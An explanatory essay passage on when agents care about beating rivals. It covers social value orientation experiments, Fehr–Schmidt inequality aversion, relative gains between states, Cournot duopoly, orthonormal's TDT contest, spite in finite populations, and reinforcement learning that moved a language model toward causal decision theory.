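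Some psychologists suspected that players competed because the stakes were low. Players bored with cooperating for pennies might start trying to beat each other for fun. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967) tested this in *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Fifty pairs each played twenty rounds for imaginary dollars, a few cents or real dollars. Subjects cooperated about 46% of the time for imaginary dollars, 38% for the smallest real stakes and 31% for the larger ones. Pairs playing for real dollars lost an average of $14.80 between them. Real money did not make subjects more cooperative. But the game was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so they may have defected to earn more rather than to get ahead of each other.

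David Messick and Charles McClintock took a more direct approach in 1968, using games where a player chooses between ways of giving points to herself and another person. They distinguished players who seek the most for themselves, the largest total or the largest lead. Psychologists now call this difference social value orientation. One common test item offers 480 points for oneself and 80 for the other, 540 and 280, or 480 each. A competitive player picks the first option, which gives her the largest lead but 60 fewer points than the second.

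A later version of the measure gives people an angle instead of a type. An angle of 0° means no concern for others, and a negative angle means wanting others to have less. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual cut-offs, which class people as competitive below −12.04°, individualist up to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15° and altruist above that. If the angle gives the ratio between the two weights, k is minus its tangent, and the competitive range starts at a k of about 0.21. Correlated agents with that k would cooperate only if p were at least about 0.4, twice what agents with k = 0 need. Some people in the individualist range would value an opponent's points at more than a fifth of their own, enough to make cooperation dominant in the running example. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that "individualist" doesn't always mean k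 = 0.

In *The Sharing Game*, Kennelly and Fantino (2007) tested how steady such preferences are. Each of 200 students made twenty choices between two options, such as 7 points for herself and 9 for another player, or 5 for herself and 3 for the other player. The other player did not exist. The experimenters told half the students that it was a person and the rest that it was a computer, which made no difference. In every pair, the competitive choice reduced the other player's points by three times as much as the student's. A student with a fixed k should therefore have made the competitive choice every time if k was above 1/3, and never if it was below.

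Some students followed one of those patterns, but the most common pattern was to mix the two choices so that both players ended up with the same total. Students whose points were worth money took the larger payoff for themselves 59% of the time, compared with 39% for those playing for points alone. Only the group without money had a cluster of students who always made the competitive choice. Words such as "game" and "player" were also associated with more competitive choices. What looks like a wish to get ahead may partly be a guess about what one is supposed to do in a game.

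Outside the laboratory, Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. On the simple formula, that choice requires a k above about 0.29. However, the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have wanted a higher relative income as a means to getting a better house.

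The answers also depended on what was at stake. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, collects findings from this survey and later ones. People cared most about their relative standing in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about their standing in vacation time. In a 2005 study by the same authors, health and safety were also among the areas where relative standing mattered least. So a person may have a high k for attractiveness and a k near zero for vacation time, in which case no single number describes how much she cares about other people's payoffs.

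### Disliking inequality in either direction

The students who evened out the totals in the Sharing Game wanted neither to win nor simply to earn the most. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for people who dislike inequality. For two players, it is

utility = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead).

Only one of the two amounts can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α ≥ β, so that being behind lowers utility at least as much as being ahead, and that 0 ≤ β < 1. An agent with k between 0 and 1 ranks outcomes the same way as this formula with α = k/(1 − k) and β = −k/(1 − k). Its β is negative because it likes being ahead, whereas an inequality-averse agent would give up some of its lead.

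The formula fits the students who evened out their totals. Over two identical choices, taking 7 for themselves and giving the other player 9 both times yields totals of 14 and 18, while taking each option once gives both players 12. Evening out has higher utility when 12 > 14 − 4α, that is, when α > 0.5.

In the running example, mutual cooperation is still worth 5 and mutual defection 1. A lone defector's utility falls from 6 to 6 − 6β, and a lone cooperator's from 0 to −6α. If β is above 1/6, the agent would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but it still defects on a defector. It therefore has no dominant move, so its choice depends on what it expects its opponent to do. Correlated agents of this kind do better to cooperate when p is above (1 + 6α)/(5 + 6α), which is 0.5 at α = 0.5. This threshold doesn't depend on β, because a cooperator is never ahead of its opponent.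 It stays below 1 however large α is, because these agents always prefer 5 each to 1 each.

*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* uses only the α half of the formula to explain play in H4. With α = 1, a player should defect if she expects fewer than half of her opponents to cooperate, to avoid getting 1 while an opponent gets 3. That may account for some of the defections. But the essay also suggests that some subjects preferred 3–1 to 4–4. Nobody is behind at 4–4, so α can't explain that preference, and those subjects would have to enjoy being ahead.

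Other experiments cast doubt on inequality aversion as the main motive. Charness and Rabin (2002) tested it directly with simple games and found that subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. Subjects also became less willing to make sacrifices when others would not, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. So the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff can depend on how the other person has behaved. The standard answer can accommodate this, as long as "everything the agent cares about in an outcome" includes how the outcome came about.

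### Tests on language models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave similar choices to eight large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Each model chose from a menu of points for itself and another model. One menu offered 5 for itself and 7 for the other, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. An agent using the simple formula would take the first option if its k were below 1/6, the second if k were between 1/6 and 2/3, the third if k were between 2/3 and 3/4, and the fourth if k were above 3/4.

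Some models gave up points to reduce the other's advantage, and others took as many as they could get. Most denied any such motive when asked directly, yet several changed their choices once the researchers introduced competition. But the prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so the models might reasonably have concluded that their task was to win. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

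*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the Fehr–Schmidt weights for Google's Gemma from its play in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The estimates were about 0.45 for α and 0.54 for β, whereas in humans α is usually larger than β. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that Gemma accepts any positive offer, because the formula implies that an agent with that α should reject offers below about 24% of the total.

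Many of these tests can't detect a wish to get ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified up to 94% of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in a shared-resource game as individualistic, but its only categories were prosocial and individualistic. In people, social value orientation is associated with cooperation, as *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports for one sequential game. The link is weaker in language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different personas, measured their preferences with fifteen standard tests, and had them play three social dilemmas. The measured preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical model fitted to play in one dilemma helped predict play in the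 others.

Abels and his co-authors estimated preferences and decision errors together because the same move can have several causes. A player may cooperate because it cares about the other player, hopes to get something back, or has misjudged its opponent. A move that looks selfish may come from failing to plan ahead. This applies to the students and the H4 players too.

### Why money is a poor measure of utility

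A student in the Sharing Game who always made the competitive choice earned $6.72 and left the other player with $3.36. One who always took the larger payoff earned $10.08, or 50% more, while the other player got $13.44. If the first student's k was 0.5, she subtracted half the other player's payoff from her own, so her result was worth 6.72 − 1.68 = 5.04 to her, and the second student's result would have been worth only 10.08 − 6.72 = 3.36. If the second student's k was 0, each student had reason to prefer her own result to the other's. Ranking the two by their earnings assumes that k is 0 for both.

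Ranking them by their leads is no better, since it assumes that k is 1. Either score could make a sensible choice look like a mistake, so judging whether the student chose well requires independent evidence of what she wanted.

Telling people to care only about their own payoffs doesn't fully solve the problem. Gumpert and his co-authors instructed their subjects to maximize their own earnings without regard to the other player's, and Hofstadter's letter asked much the same of his friends. But the friend who didn't want to appear in print as a defector got something from cooperating besides his $15.

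## Can wanting to beat a rival raise an agent's own payoff?

An agent that wants only its own payoff can still have reason to care how a rival does. A rival that gets ahead now may use its lead to take something from the agent later. Rivals may also treat an agent differently once they know it wants to beat them, which sometimes raises its payoff. Scholars of international politics have argued mostly about how a lead can be used, while economists have studied how rivals respond to a competitive agent.

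### Relative gains between states

Realists in international relations think that states worry about relative gains, because no authority stands above them to keep the peace. Liberal institutionalists think that states care mainly about absolute gains, so they expect more cooperation. Joseph Grieco defended the realists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state's security depends on its power relative to others, so it will turn down a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more. He wrote the state's utility as

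U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco's k multiplies the gap, whereas the k used earlier multiplies the rival's whole payoff, so his values convert to smaller ones on that scale.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal that brings a state 25 units and its partner 60. If Grieco's k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. But Grieco had also said that a state refuses when its partner gains more, so Lieshout concluded that the formula does not express the realist view accurately. He also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens if there is no deal. For example, a state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

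Both objections seem right, but they count against the flat refusal more than against the formula, because a state can dislike being behind and still accept 25 units.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, while most others in the debate had traced it to what states want. In his model, a relative loss matters when the other side could use its lead militarily. When the losses from fighting would be too great for any state to try it, states that previously worried about relative gains can cooperate.

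Lieshout's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a state cares only about its own total payoff over time, and each unit by which its partner gets ahead lowers the state's later payoff by c units. The deal is then worth 25 − 35c to the state. This is Grieco's formula with c in place of his k, but c depends on things like weapons and geography. If the losses from fighting became too large for it to be worthwhile, c would fall to zero and the state would accept the deal without any change in its preferences.

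The political scientist Steven Miller discusses a later article by Powell in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Powell argued that scholars had treated a state's concern for relative gains as a cause, when it is an effect that needs explaining. Miller adds that many disputes between states resemble dividing a dollar, where one side can get more only if the other gets less. An agent that wants the most for itself will then make the same demands as one that wants the biggest lead, so we can't tell the two apart.

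Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that these worries generally weaken as the number of states grows. Suppose a state cares only about its payoff minus the average payoff of the other states. With two states, the deal that brings it 25 and its partner 60 is worth 25 − 60 = −35. With four states, two of which gain nothing, the same deal is worth 25 − 20 = 5, because the state falls behind its partner but gets ahead of the other two.

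This depends on what states compare. The worries can persist if states care about percentage gaps and their number has grown because one of them broke up. Having many states also does little to reduce the worries if the partner is the only neighbour with an army on the border.

### When defectors could use their lead

The correlated agents in a prisoner's dilemma may have the same worry. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post suggested that the correlated agents would all defect if the CDT agents could build on their advantage after the game and eventually take over the world. If the game were all that ever happened, the correlated agents would cooperate and the CDT agents would do better.

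We can add this to the running example. Suppose that a player who finishes a match ahead can later take F points from the player who finishes behind. A lone defector now gets 6 + F and a lone cooperator gets −F. If the correlated agents all defect, nobody finishes ahead. They therefore do better by cooperating when

p > (1 + F) / (5 + F).

The threshold is 0.2 when F is 0, as before, and 0.5 when F is 3. At p = 0.9, cooperating is the better policy unless F is above 35. But a takeover would probably hurt every correlated agent, including those who never met a defector. If each of them loses more than 3.5 points, they should defect at p = 0.9, because cooperating earns them 4.5 before that loss and defecting earns 1.

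Miller says that a game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other. That is true of a repeated game, which ends when one player is gone. But a single match is still a prisoner's dilemma, because we can include the later losses in the payoffs, and the payoffs still have the order T > R > P > S.

Ruth could cite this case to defend her attention to the score. She would be right that the correlated agents should not let defectors get ahead, but the reason is that doing so would leave those agents with less.

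### Two firms in one market

Wanting to beat a rival can also raise an agent's own payoff when being ahead brings no further benefit. One example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to make without seeing the other's choice. In this example, production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output.

If firm A makes a units and firm B makes b, A's profit is a(120 − a − b). For a given b, this is highest when

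a = 60 − b/2.

The same rule applies to B. If both firms care only about their own profit, each makes 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

Now suppose that A wants the largest possible lead over B. Its lead is

(a − b)(120 − a − b) = (120a − a²) − (120b − b²).

A controls only the part with a in it, which is highest at a = 60 whatever B does. If B knows this and wants only its own profit, it produces 60 − 30 = 30 units. The price is then 30, so A earns 1,800 and B earns 900.

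| A wants | B wants | Outputs (A, B) | Price | Profits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | Own profit | 40, 40 | 40 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| Largest lead | Own profit | 60, 30 | 30 | 1,800, 900 |
| Largest lead | Largest lead | 60, 60 | 0 | 0, 0 |

A earns 200 more than it would have if it wanted only profit, because B cuts its output to stop the price from falling further. In this market, no other value of k would earn A more against a rival that wants only its own profit.

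The advantage disappears if B wants the largest lead too. Each firm then produces 60 units, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. Against such a rival, A would earn 900 if it wanted only its own profit.

Suppose instead that each firm's owner wants only profit but can hire a manager with any k, and that each manager knows the other's k. The owners reach an equilibrium when both managers have a k of 1/3, because neither owner can then gain by hiring a different manager. Each firm makes 45 units and earns 1,350, but would earn 1,600 if both managers cared only about profit.

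### When a competitive preference pays

In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (1997), Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi looked for general conditions under which competitive players earn more than players who care only about their own payoff. They credit John Vickers (1984) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) with earlier results of this kind for markets like the one above. In the 1997 paper, competitive players care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the average payoff, so a firm that cares only about its lead is a more extreme case.

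Koçkesen and his co-authors study games that treat all players alike apart from their preferences. In some of these games, actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player's best action rises when others raise theirs. Prices often work this way, since a firm can charge more when its rivals do. They proved that a single competitive player in such a game earns more than everyone else in any equilibrium where it acts differently from them.

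With two players, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the competitive player chose b, the other chose a, and the competitive player earned less. Since a is a best response to b, and the actions are complements, a is an even better response to a than b is. The competitive player could therefore raise its own payoff and draw level with the other player by switching to a. It would want to switch, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

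Other games involve strategic substitutes, where a player's best action falls when others raise theirs, as with output in the two-firm market. In these games, the result for a single competitive player also requires that raising one player's action always hurts the others or always helps them, and that the game has no asymmetric equilibrium when everyone cares only about their own payoff. With several competitive players, the theorems further require that whoever takes the higher action always earns more, or always earns less, and they cover only equilibria where players with the same preferences act alike.

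The condition about lopsided equilibria matters in the hawk–dove game, where each player can be aggressive or give way. Koçkesen and colleagues use a version where two players who give way get 10 each, two aggressive players get 1 each, and an aggressive player facing one who gives way gets 15 while the other gets 5. A mildly competitive player can get stuck with the 5, because being aggressive too would leave it with only 1. On the simple formula, this can happen if k is below 2/7. A player with a higher k is always aggressive, and a rival that knows this and wants only its own payoff gives way, so the more competitive player gets 15.

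In *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, Hehenkamp found that wanting to beat a rival can also be an advantage outside games of strategic complements and substitutes, for example in some contests where two players spend resources to win a prize.

These theorems show that a competitive player earns more than its rivals in the same game, not that it earns more than it would have without the competitive preference. In the two-firm market it does both, but in a market where firms compete on price it may not. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 60 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both want only profit, they charge 40 and earn 1,600 each. If one firm instead wants the largest lead in profit over its rival, it charges 30, and the rival responds by charging 37.50. The competitive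 firm then earns about 1,463 and its rival about 1,406, so it beats its rival, but both earn less than when they wanted only profit.

In this price market, a firm would earn more if its rival knew that it cared slightly about the rival's profit. With a k of about −0.26, the firm charges nearly 43, the rival raises its own price a little, and the firm earns about 1,607 while the rival earns about 1,658. Ruth would prefer the competitive firm, which earns more than its rival but roughly 144 less than the friendly firm.

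A competitive preference doesn't help in the running prisoner's dilemma either. CDT agents defect anyway, and correlated agents would defect against a player if they could see that it wanted to beat them.

### Why rivals have to see the preference

In the two-firm market, B makes only 30 units because it expects A to make 60. If B wrongly believed that A wanted only profit, B would make 40. A would still make 60, so the price would fall to 20, and A would earn 1,200 and B 800. A's lead of 400 could matter if payoffs decided which firms survived, but A would earn 400 less than if it had wanted only profit.

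A earns more if B makes the opposite mistake. If B wrongly believes that A wants the largest lead, B makes 30 units, and A can make 45 and earn 2,025. For any given output from B, a firm that wants only profit earns at least as much as one that wants a lead, because it chooses the most profitable output. A therefore benefits when B believes that A wants a lead, and would earn more if that belief were false. But B would eventually notice that A was making 45 units, so actually wanting to win may be the easiest way for A to maintain B's belief.

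The defector in Dai's population earns 6 from a cooperator only while the cooperator can't tell it is a defector. The competitive firm, by contrast, needs its rival to know what it wants in order to earn its extra 200.

Koçkesen and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply their results to a firm whose owner hires a manager. The manager's contract rewards relative profit, and the rival firm knows its terms. They prove that the owner will always give relative profit some weight in a Cournot duopoly that meets their conditions. But they acknowledge other economists' objection that rivals often can't see such contracts. An owner could also show the rival one contract and privately agree on another with the manager.

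Profit is therefore a poor guide to how well each firm chose. When A earns 1,800 and B earns 900, B has still chosen well, since 30 units is its most profitable response to A's 60. If B had also made 60, it would have earned nothing. A could have earned 225 more by making 45 units in response to B's 30, so its choice would have been a mistake if it had wanted only profit. Both firms could be following CDT, since each makes the output that best serves its goal given what the other makes. They would then earn different amounts because they have different goals and B knows this.

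## What changes when payoffs decide who plays next?

Firm A's lead over firm B would matter a great deal if only the richer firm stayed in business. A lead also matters when payoffs determine how many offspring each agent has. If a defector outscores agents who cooperate because they reason alike, the next round has more defectors, and the cooperating agents face them more often.

### A contest among three players

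In August 2011 a LessWrong contributor called orthonormal described a contest that TDT agents didn't win, even though it seemed fair to them. Omega keeps a population of agents and repeatedly picks three at random. It wipes their memories, shows each of them the others' source code, and asks each in private whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives each of the other two players 3 children and the agent itself none, while defecting gives the agent 2 children and the others none. The children join the population and use their parent's decision theory, while the parents do not return. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and doesn't care how many other agents have, even agents that reason as it does.

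CDT agents always defect here, so orthonormal replaced them with DefectBots, simple programs that always defect. Unlike the players in Dai's game, the TDT agents can see whom they are facing, and their choice depends on who the other players are.

| Players | What the TDT agents do | Children per TDT agent | Children per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | Cooperate | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents, one defector | Cooperate | 3 | 8 |
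| One TDT agent, two defectors | Defect | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | – | 2 |

In the second row, the TDT agents' moves will match, so each gets 3 children if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. They cooperate, and the defector gets 3 children from each of them plus its own 2. Its total of 8 is more than anyone gets when all three players cooperate.

Let p be the share of TDT agents in a large population. A TDT agent has two TDT partners with probability p², one with probability 2p(1 − p), and none with probability (1 − p)². Its average number of children is

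6p² + 3 × 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 6p + 2(1 − p)².

A defector gets 8 children if both of its partners are TDT agents and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 + 6p². Subtracting this from the TDT average leaves

2p(1 − 2p).

The difference is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. Defectors do well while they are rare, because they often find two TDT agents to exploit. As they become common, they meet each other more often and do worse. From any mixed starting point, the two groups end up equal in number.

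At that point every agent averages 3.5 children, whereas agents in a population of only TDT agents would average 6. Orthonormal wrote that the TDT agents' rate of reproduction falls below 30% of what it would be without defectors. *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key*, which orthonormal posted the following month, gives the calculation. An average match produces 5.25 TDT children when the groups are equal, compared with 18 when all three players are TDT agents. But when the groups are equal, the average match contains only one and a half TDT agents instead of three, so the rate for each agent falls only to 3.5/6, or about 58%, of what it would be without defectors.

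The TDT agents do much worse if cooperating is only slightly more productive than defecting. Suppose that cooperating gives c children to each of the others and defecting gives d children to oneself, with c a little larger than d. The share of TDT agents then settles at

2(c − d) / (2c − d).

With orthonormal's alternative payoffs of 201 and 200, TDT agents make up 1/101 of the population, so defectors outnumber them by 100 to 1. Whenever two TDT agents meet a defector, they still cooperate to get 201 children each instead of 200, which gives the defector an extra 402 children.

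### Refusing to feed the defectors

The TDT agents could instead cooperate only when both other players are TDT agents. In a match with one defector, each TDT agent would then have 2 children instead of 3, but the defector would have 2 instead of 8. TDT agents would average 2 + 4p² children, while defectors would always have 2. The TDT agents would therefore do better whenever their share p is above zero, and the defectors would dwindle.

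The strict policy initially lowers the TDT agents' average, from 3.5 children to 3 when the groups are equal. To see when later gains make up for this loss, we can assume that everyone plays once per generation and track the descendants of one average TDT agent.

| Generation | Share of TDT agents under the strict policy | Children per TDT agent under the strict policy | Living descendants, strict policy | Living descendants, original policy |
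|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3.44 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 4.08 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 4.82 | 203 | 150 |

An agent that counts its children, grandchildren or great-grandchildren does better under the original policy, but one that counts its great-great-grandchildren does better under the strict policy.

Orthonormal also entered a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. A CliqueBot gets what a defector would get in its place, except when both its partners are CliqueBots. Then it has 6 children, while a defector would have 2. So CliqueBots drive out defectors, just as strict TDT agents would.

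CliqueBots also beat TDT agents that follow the original policy. When two such agents play with a CliqueBot, they cooperate with each other, while the CliqueBot defects and gets 8 children. If the population contains only these two types and a share z are CliqueBots, a CliqueBot averages 8z² − 6z + 2 more children than a TDT agent. This lead never falls below 0.875. When the population contains all three types, orthonormal found that CliqueBots eventually take over from any starting mix. While most of the population are defectors, the TDT agents can briefly have more children than the CliqueBots, but they lose that advantage as they multiply.

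CliqueBots don't need to reason to do any of this. They win because no outsider benefits from their cooperation. They would have no such edge against strict TDT agents, since each group would cooperate only within itself and the larger group would grow faster. CliqueBots can also be too exclusive. If two of them meet an agent that always cooperates, they defect and get 5 children each, whereas two TDT agents would cooperate and get 6 each.

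### What were the agents trying to maximize?

Many readers answered orthonormal's puzzle by denying that the TDT agents had lost. Orthonormal had told the agents to maximize their own children, and they did. One commenter said that counting the defectors' children against the TDT agents treats the contest as zero-sum, when the point of a prisoner's dilemma is that it isn't. Another objected that the TDT agents would have far more children in the long run if they all turned into CliqueBots. Others replied that the agents' descendants would have those children, and that the agents don't care about their descendants, just as they don't care that they would make more paperclips if they turned into paperclip maximizers.

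Owen would give Ruth the same answer, and it is a good one. Orthonormal accepted it in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), admitting to a "sleight of hand" in judging the agents by their long-term success after making them care only about their immediate children. In this follow-up, TDT agents that care about distant descendants cooperate only when matched with two other TDT agents, and the defectors disappear. Orthonormal added that this holds only roughly, because agents that expect the contest to end soon, or that care much less about later generations, may still prefer to let defectors benefit.

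The puzzle also depends on Omega rewarding players with children. As orthonormal pointed out, if the reward were utility instead, the original policy would also be best in the long run, because a defector's gains would not add defectors to later matches.

One commenter on the answer key thought shortsightedness was only half the problem. The contest scored TDT agents by their share of the population, so they could leave more descendants, even in the long run, and still lose by ending up in a minority. Wanting many descendants and wanting a large share are different goals, although in this contest the strict policy is the best choice for both.

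The two goals require different choices in Dai's game, where nobody can tell who is who. Suppose that the payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 are numbers of children, everyone plays once per generation, and correlated agents start as 90% of the population. Defectors average one more child, so after 13 generations the correlated agents' share has fallen to about 17%. Cooperating gives them more children than defecting only while their share is above 20%, so they now defect too, and the shares stop changing. At every earlier stage, cooperating left them with more descendants than defecting from then on would have. Agents that want the most descendants should therefore cooperate even as their share falls toward 20%, while agents that want to remain a majority should defect from the start.

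Another commenter, Douglas Knight, objected that the three-player contest was underspecified. Omega returns each trio's children to the population before picking the next trio, so an agent that is still waiting may face them. If TDT agents help defectors have more children, an agent picked later will probably meet more defectors and have fewer children of its own. So even an agent that cares only about its immediate children has to predict how its policy will change the population, rather than consider only a single match. Because this involves risk, it also has to know how much it values a second child compared with a first, not merely that it prefers more children to fewer.

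Knight described a variant in which defecting always yields one child and cooperating yields more the later a trio plays. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so fast that some agents may never get picked. Agents that dislike risk enough would all defect, each settling for one guaranteed child.

Orthonormal conceded that the simple calculation was not enough for the contest as stated. It does work if everyone plays once per generation, because an agent's policy then can't affect whom it meets. By Knight's own rough estimate, agents in the original version who value every child equally would probably still cooperate in front of a lone defector. The objection therefore makes the puzzle harder to state without showing that the agents were wrong to cooperate.

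### Harming rivals in a small population

The strict TDT agents give up a child so that a defector has several fewer. Biologists call behaviour spiteful when an animal harms itself to harm another more, and they have long argued over whether evolution can produce it. They usually ask whether the behaviour could be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare mutants cannot displace once everybody follows it. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended this idea from infinite populations to finite ones. He found that evolutionarily stable players in a finite population act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and that this tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

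A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each of N players plays all the others, and that one of them is a mutant. The mutant meets only ordinary players. An ordinary player meets the mutant in one of its N − 1 matches and other ordinary players in the rest. Comparing their averages shows that the mutant does better than the others exactly when it scores higher, in a match against an ordinary player, on

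own payoff − opponent's payoff / (N − 1)

than two ordinary players score against each other. This is the earlier formula for an agent that cares about its opponent's payoff, with k = 1/(N − 1). In a very large population k is close to zero, and selection acts on each player's own payoff. With only two players k is 1, and selection acts on the lead alone. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) defines stability for that case directly: a strategy is stable if a player using it never earns less than a rival using any other strategy.

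In the game H4, two cooperators get 4 each, while a defector playing a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 1. In a population of three with one defector, the defector averages 3. Each cooperator gets 1 against the defector and 4 against the other cooperator, an average of 2.5. The defector is ahead, even though it would have averaged 4 by cooperating. With one defector among four players, everyone averages 3, and among five or more, the cooperators are ahead. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) makes the point that evolution in a finite population need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. The population of three illustrates this, since mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium of H4.

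In the hawk–dove game, the effect fades as the population grows. In the standard version, a hawk takes a resource worth V from a dove, two doves split it, and two hawks split it but together lose C from fighting. If C is larger than V, the stable proportion of hawkish play in a very large population is V/C. Setting k to 1/(N − 1) multiplies this proportion by N/(N − 2). With V = 1 and C = 2, players are hawkish half the time in a huge population, 62.5% of the time in a population of ten, and about 51% of the time in a population of a hundred. This agrees with Schaffer's finding, quoted in Neill (2004), that members of smaller populations play hawk more often.

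Some economists had argued that we can treat surviving firms as profit-maximizers because firms that maximize profit are the ones that survive. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer showed that this isn't generally true of firms with market power. Such a firm may reduce its own chances of survival by giving up some profit, but reduce its rivals' chances by more. In the earlier market, firm A gives up 400 in profit by making 60 units instead of 40, but firm B loses 800.

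This result can also occur in very large populations. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled such populations with survival depending partly on who wins each contest. In the extreme case, only the payoffs in a single match count, and the loser may switch to the winner's type. A hawk always beats a dove, so hawks spread until no doves are left. With V = 1 and C = 2, everyone then gets −1/2, although doves in an all-dove population would get 1/2 each.

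To cover cases between that extreme and the usual model, Morgan and Steiglitz used a weight that works just as k does. In their simulations of 1,000 animals, with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, the number of hawks settled at 667 with a weight of 0, 815 with 0.1, and 1,000 with 0.2. They thought the weight was probably small among wild animals, since an animal's success usually depends on more than one encounter.

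Calling such behaviour spiteful may be a mistake. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, pointed out that an animal that harms others indiscriminately also reduces competition for itself and its offspring. They measured fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. On that measure, harming others in a small population is selfish because it increases the animal's own fitness.

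The three players of H4 also illustrate this. If there is room for only three offspring, and players receive places in proportion to their points, the defector, with 3/8 of the points, can expect 1.125 surviving offspring. If it had cooperated, it would have earned more points but could have expected only 1 surviving offspring.

Patel and colleagues applied the same reasoning to animals that hold larger territories than they need. Knowlton and Parker had explained such territories as indiscriminate spite in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979). Patel and colleagues predicted territories of the same size but found that the owners benefit from them. They concluded that evolution can favour real spite only if animals can direct the harm at those less closely related to them.

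So we can use k = 1/(N − 1) to predict which strategies will spread, but we shouldn't read it as a preference. In a small population, even an agent that wants only surviving offspring would sometimes accept a lower payoff to harm its rivals. A state that fears what its neighbour might do with a lead has the same kind of reason to harm that neighbour.

### Training a language model against its copies

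Scores also affect later behavior when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself.

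The payoffs for R, P and S were 1, 0 and −1. T was 2 in half of the 32 prompts and 10 in the other half. Some prompts told a story, such as two stallholders choosing whether to cut their prices. Others hid the game in an unrelated task. For example, Kimi might have to write a haiku, with the score depending only on whether each copy mentioned a river. None of the prompts used words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

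At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how far it was above or below the group's average. Suppose T is 2, and 15 answers cooperate while one defects. The defector scores 2 and each cooperator about 0.87, so the training makes defecting more likely. With these payoffs, a defector always scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group. If all 16 cooperate, they all score 1, so no answer is above average and none gets reinforced.

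Training had converged by step 70. The researchers published Kimi's answers to the stallholder prompt from three points in training. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi kept its price up because its copy would do the same. At step 70, it recognized that the copy would reason the same way, but it cut its price because cutting was better whatever the copy did.

The change also spread to abstract questions. When asked a thousand times which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before the training. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi also said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin was irrational, which it had never said before the training.

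The researchers' explanation is that the training rewards each answer for its effect while treating the other answers as given, as a CDT agent treats its opponent's move. This is a same-seat comparison. They cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that certain learning algorithms can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT. In the whole-policy comparison, with T at 2, the copies get 1 each if they all cooperate and 0 each if they all defect. The training never makes that comparison, because all 16 answers come from the same version of the model.

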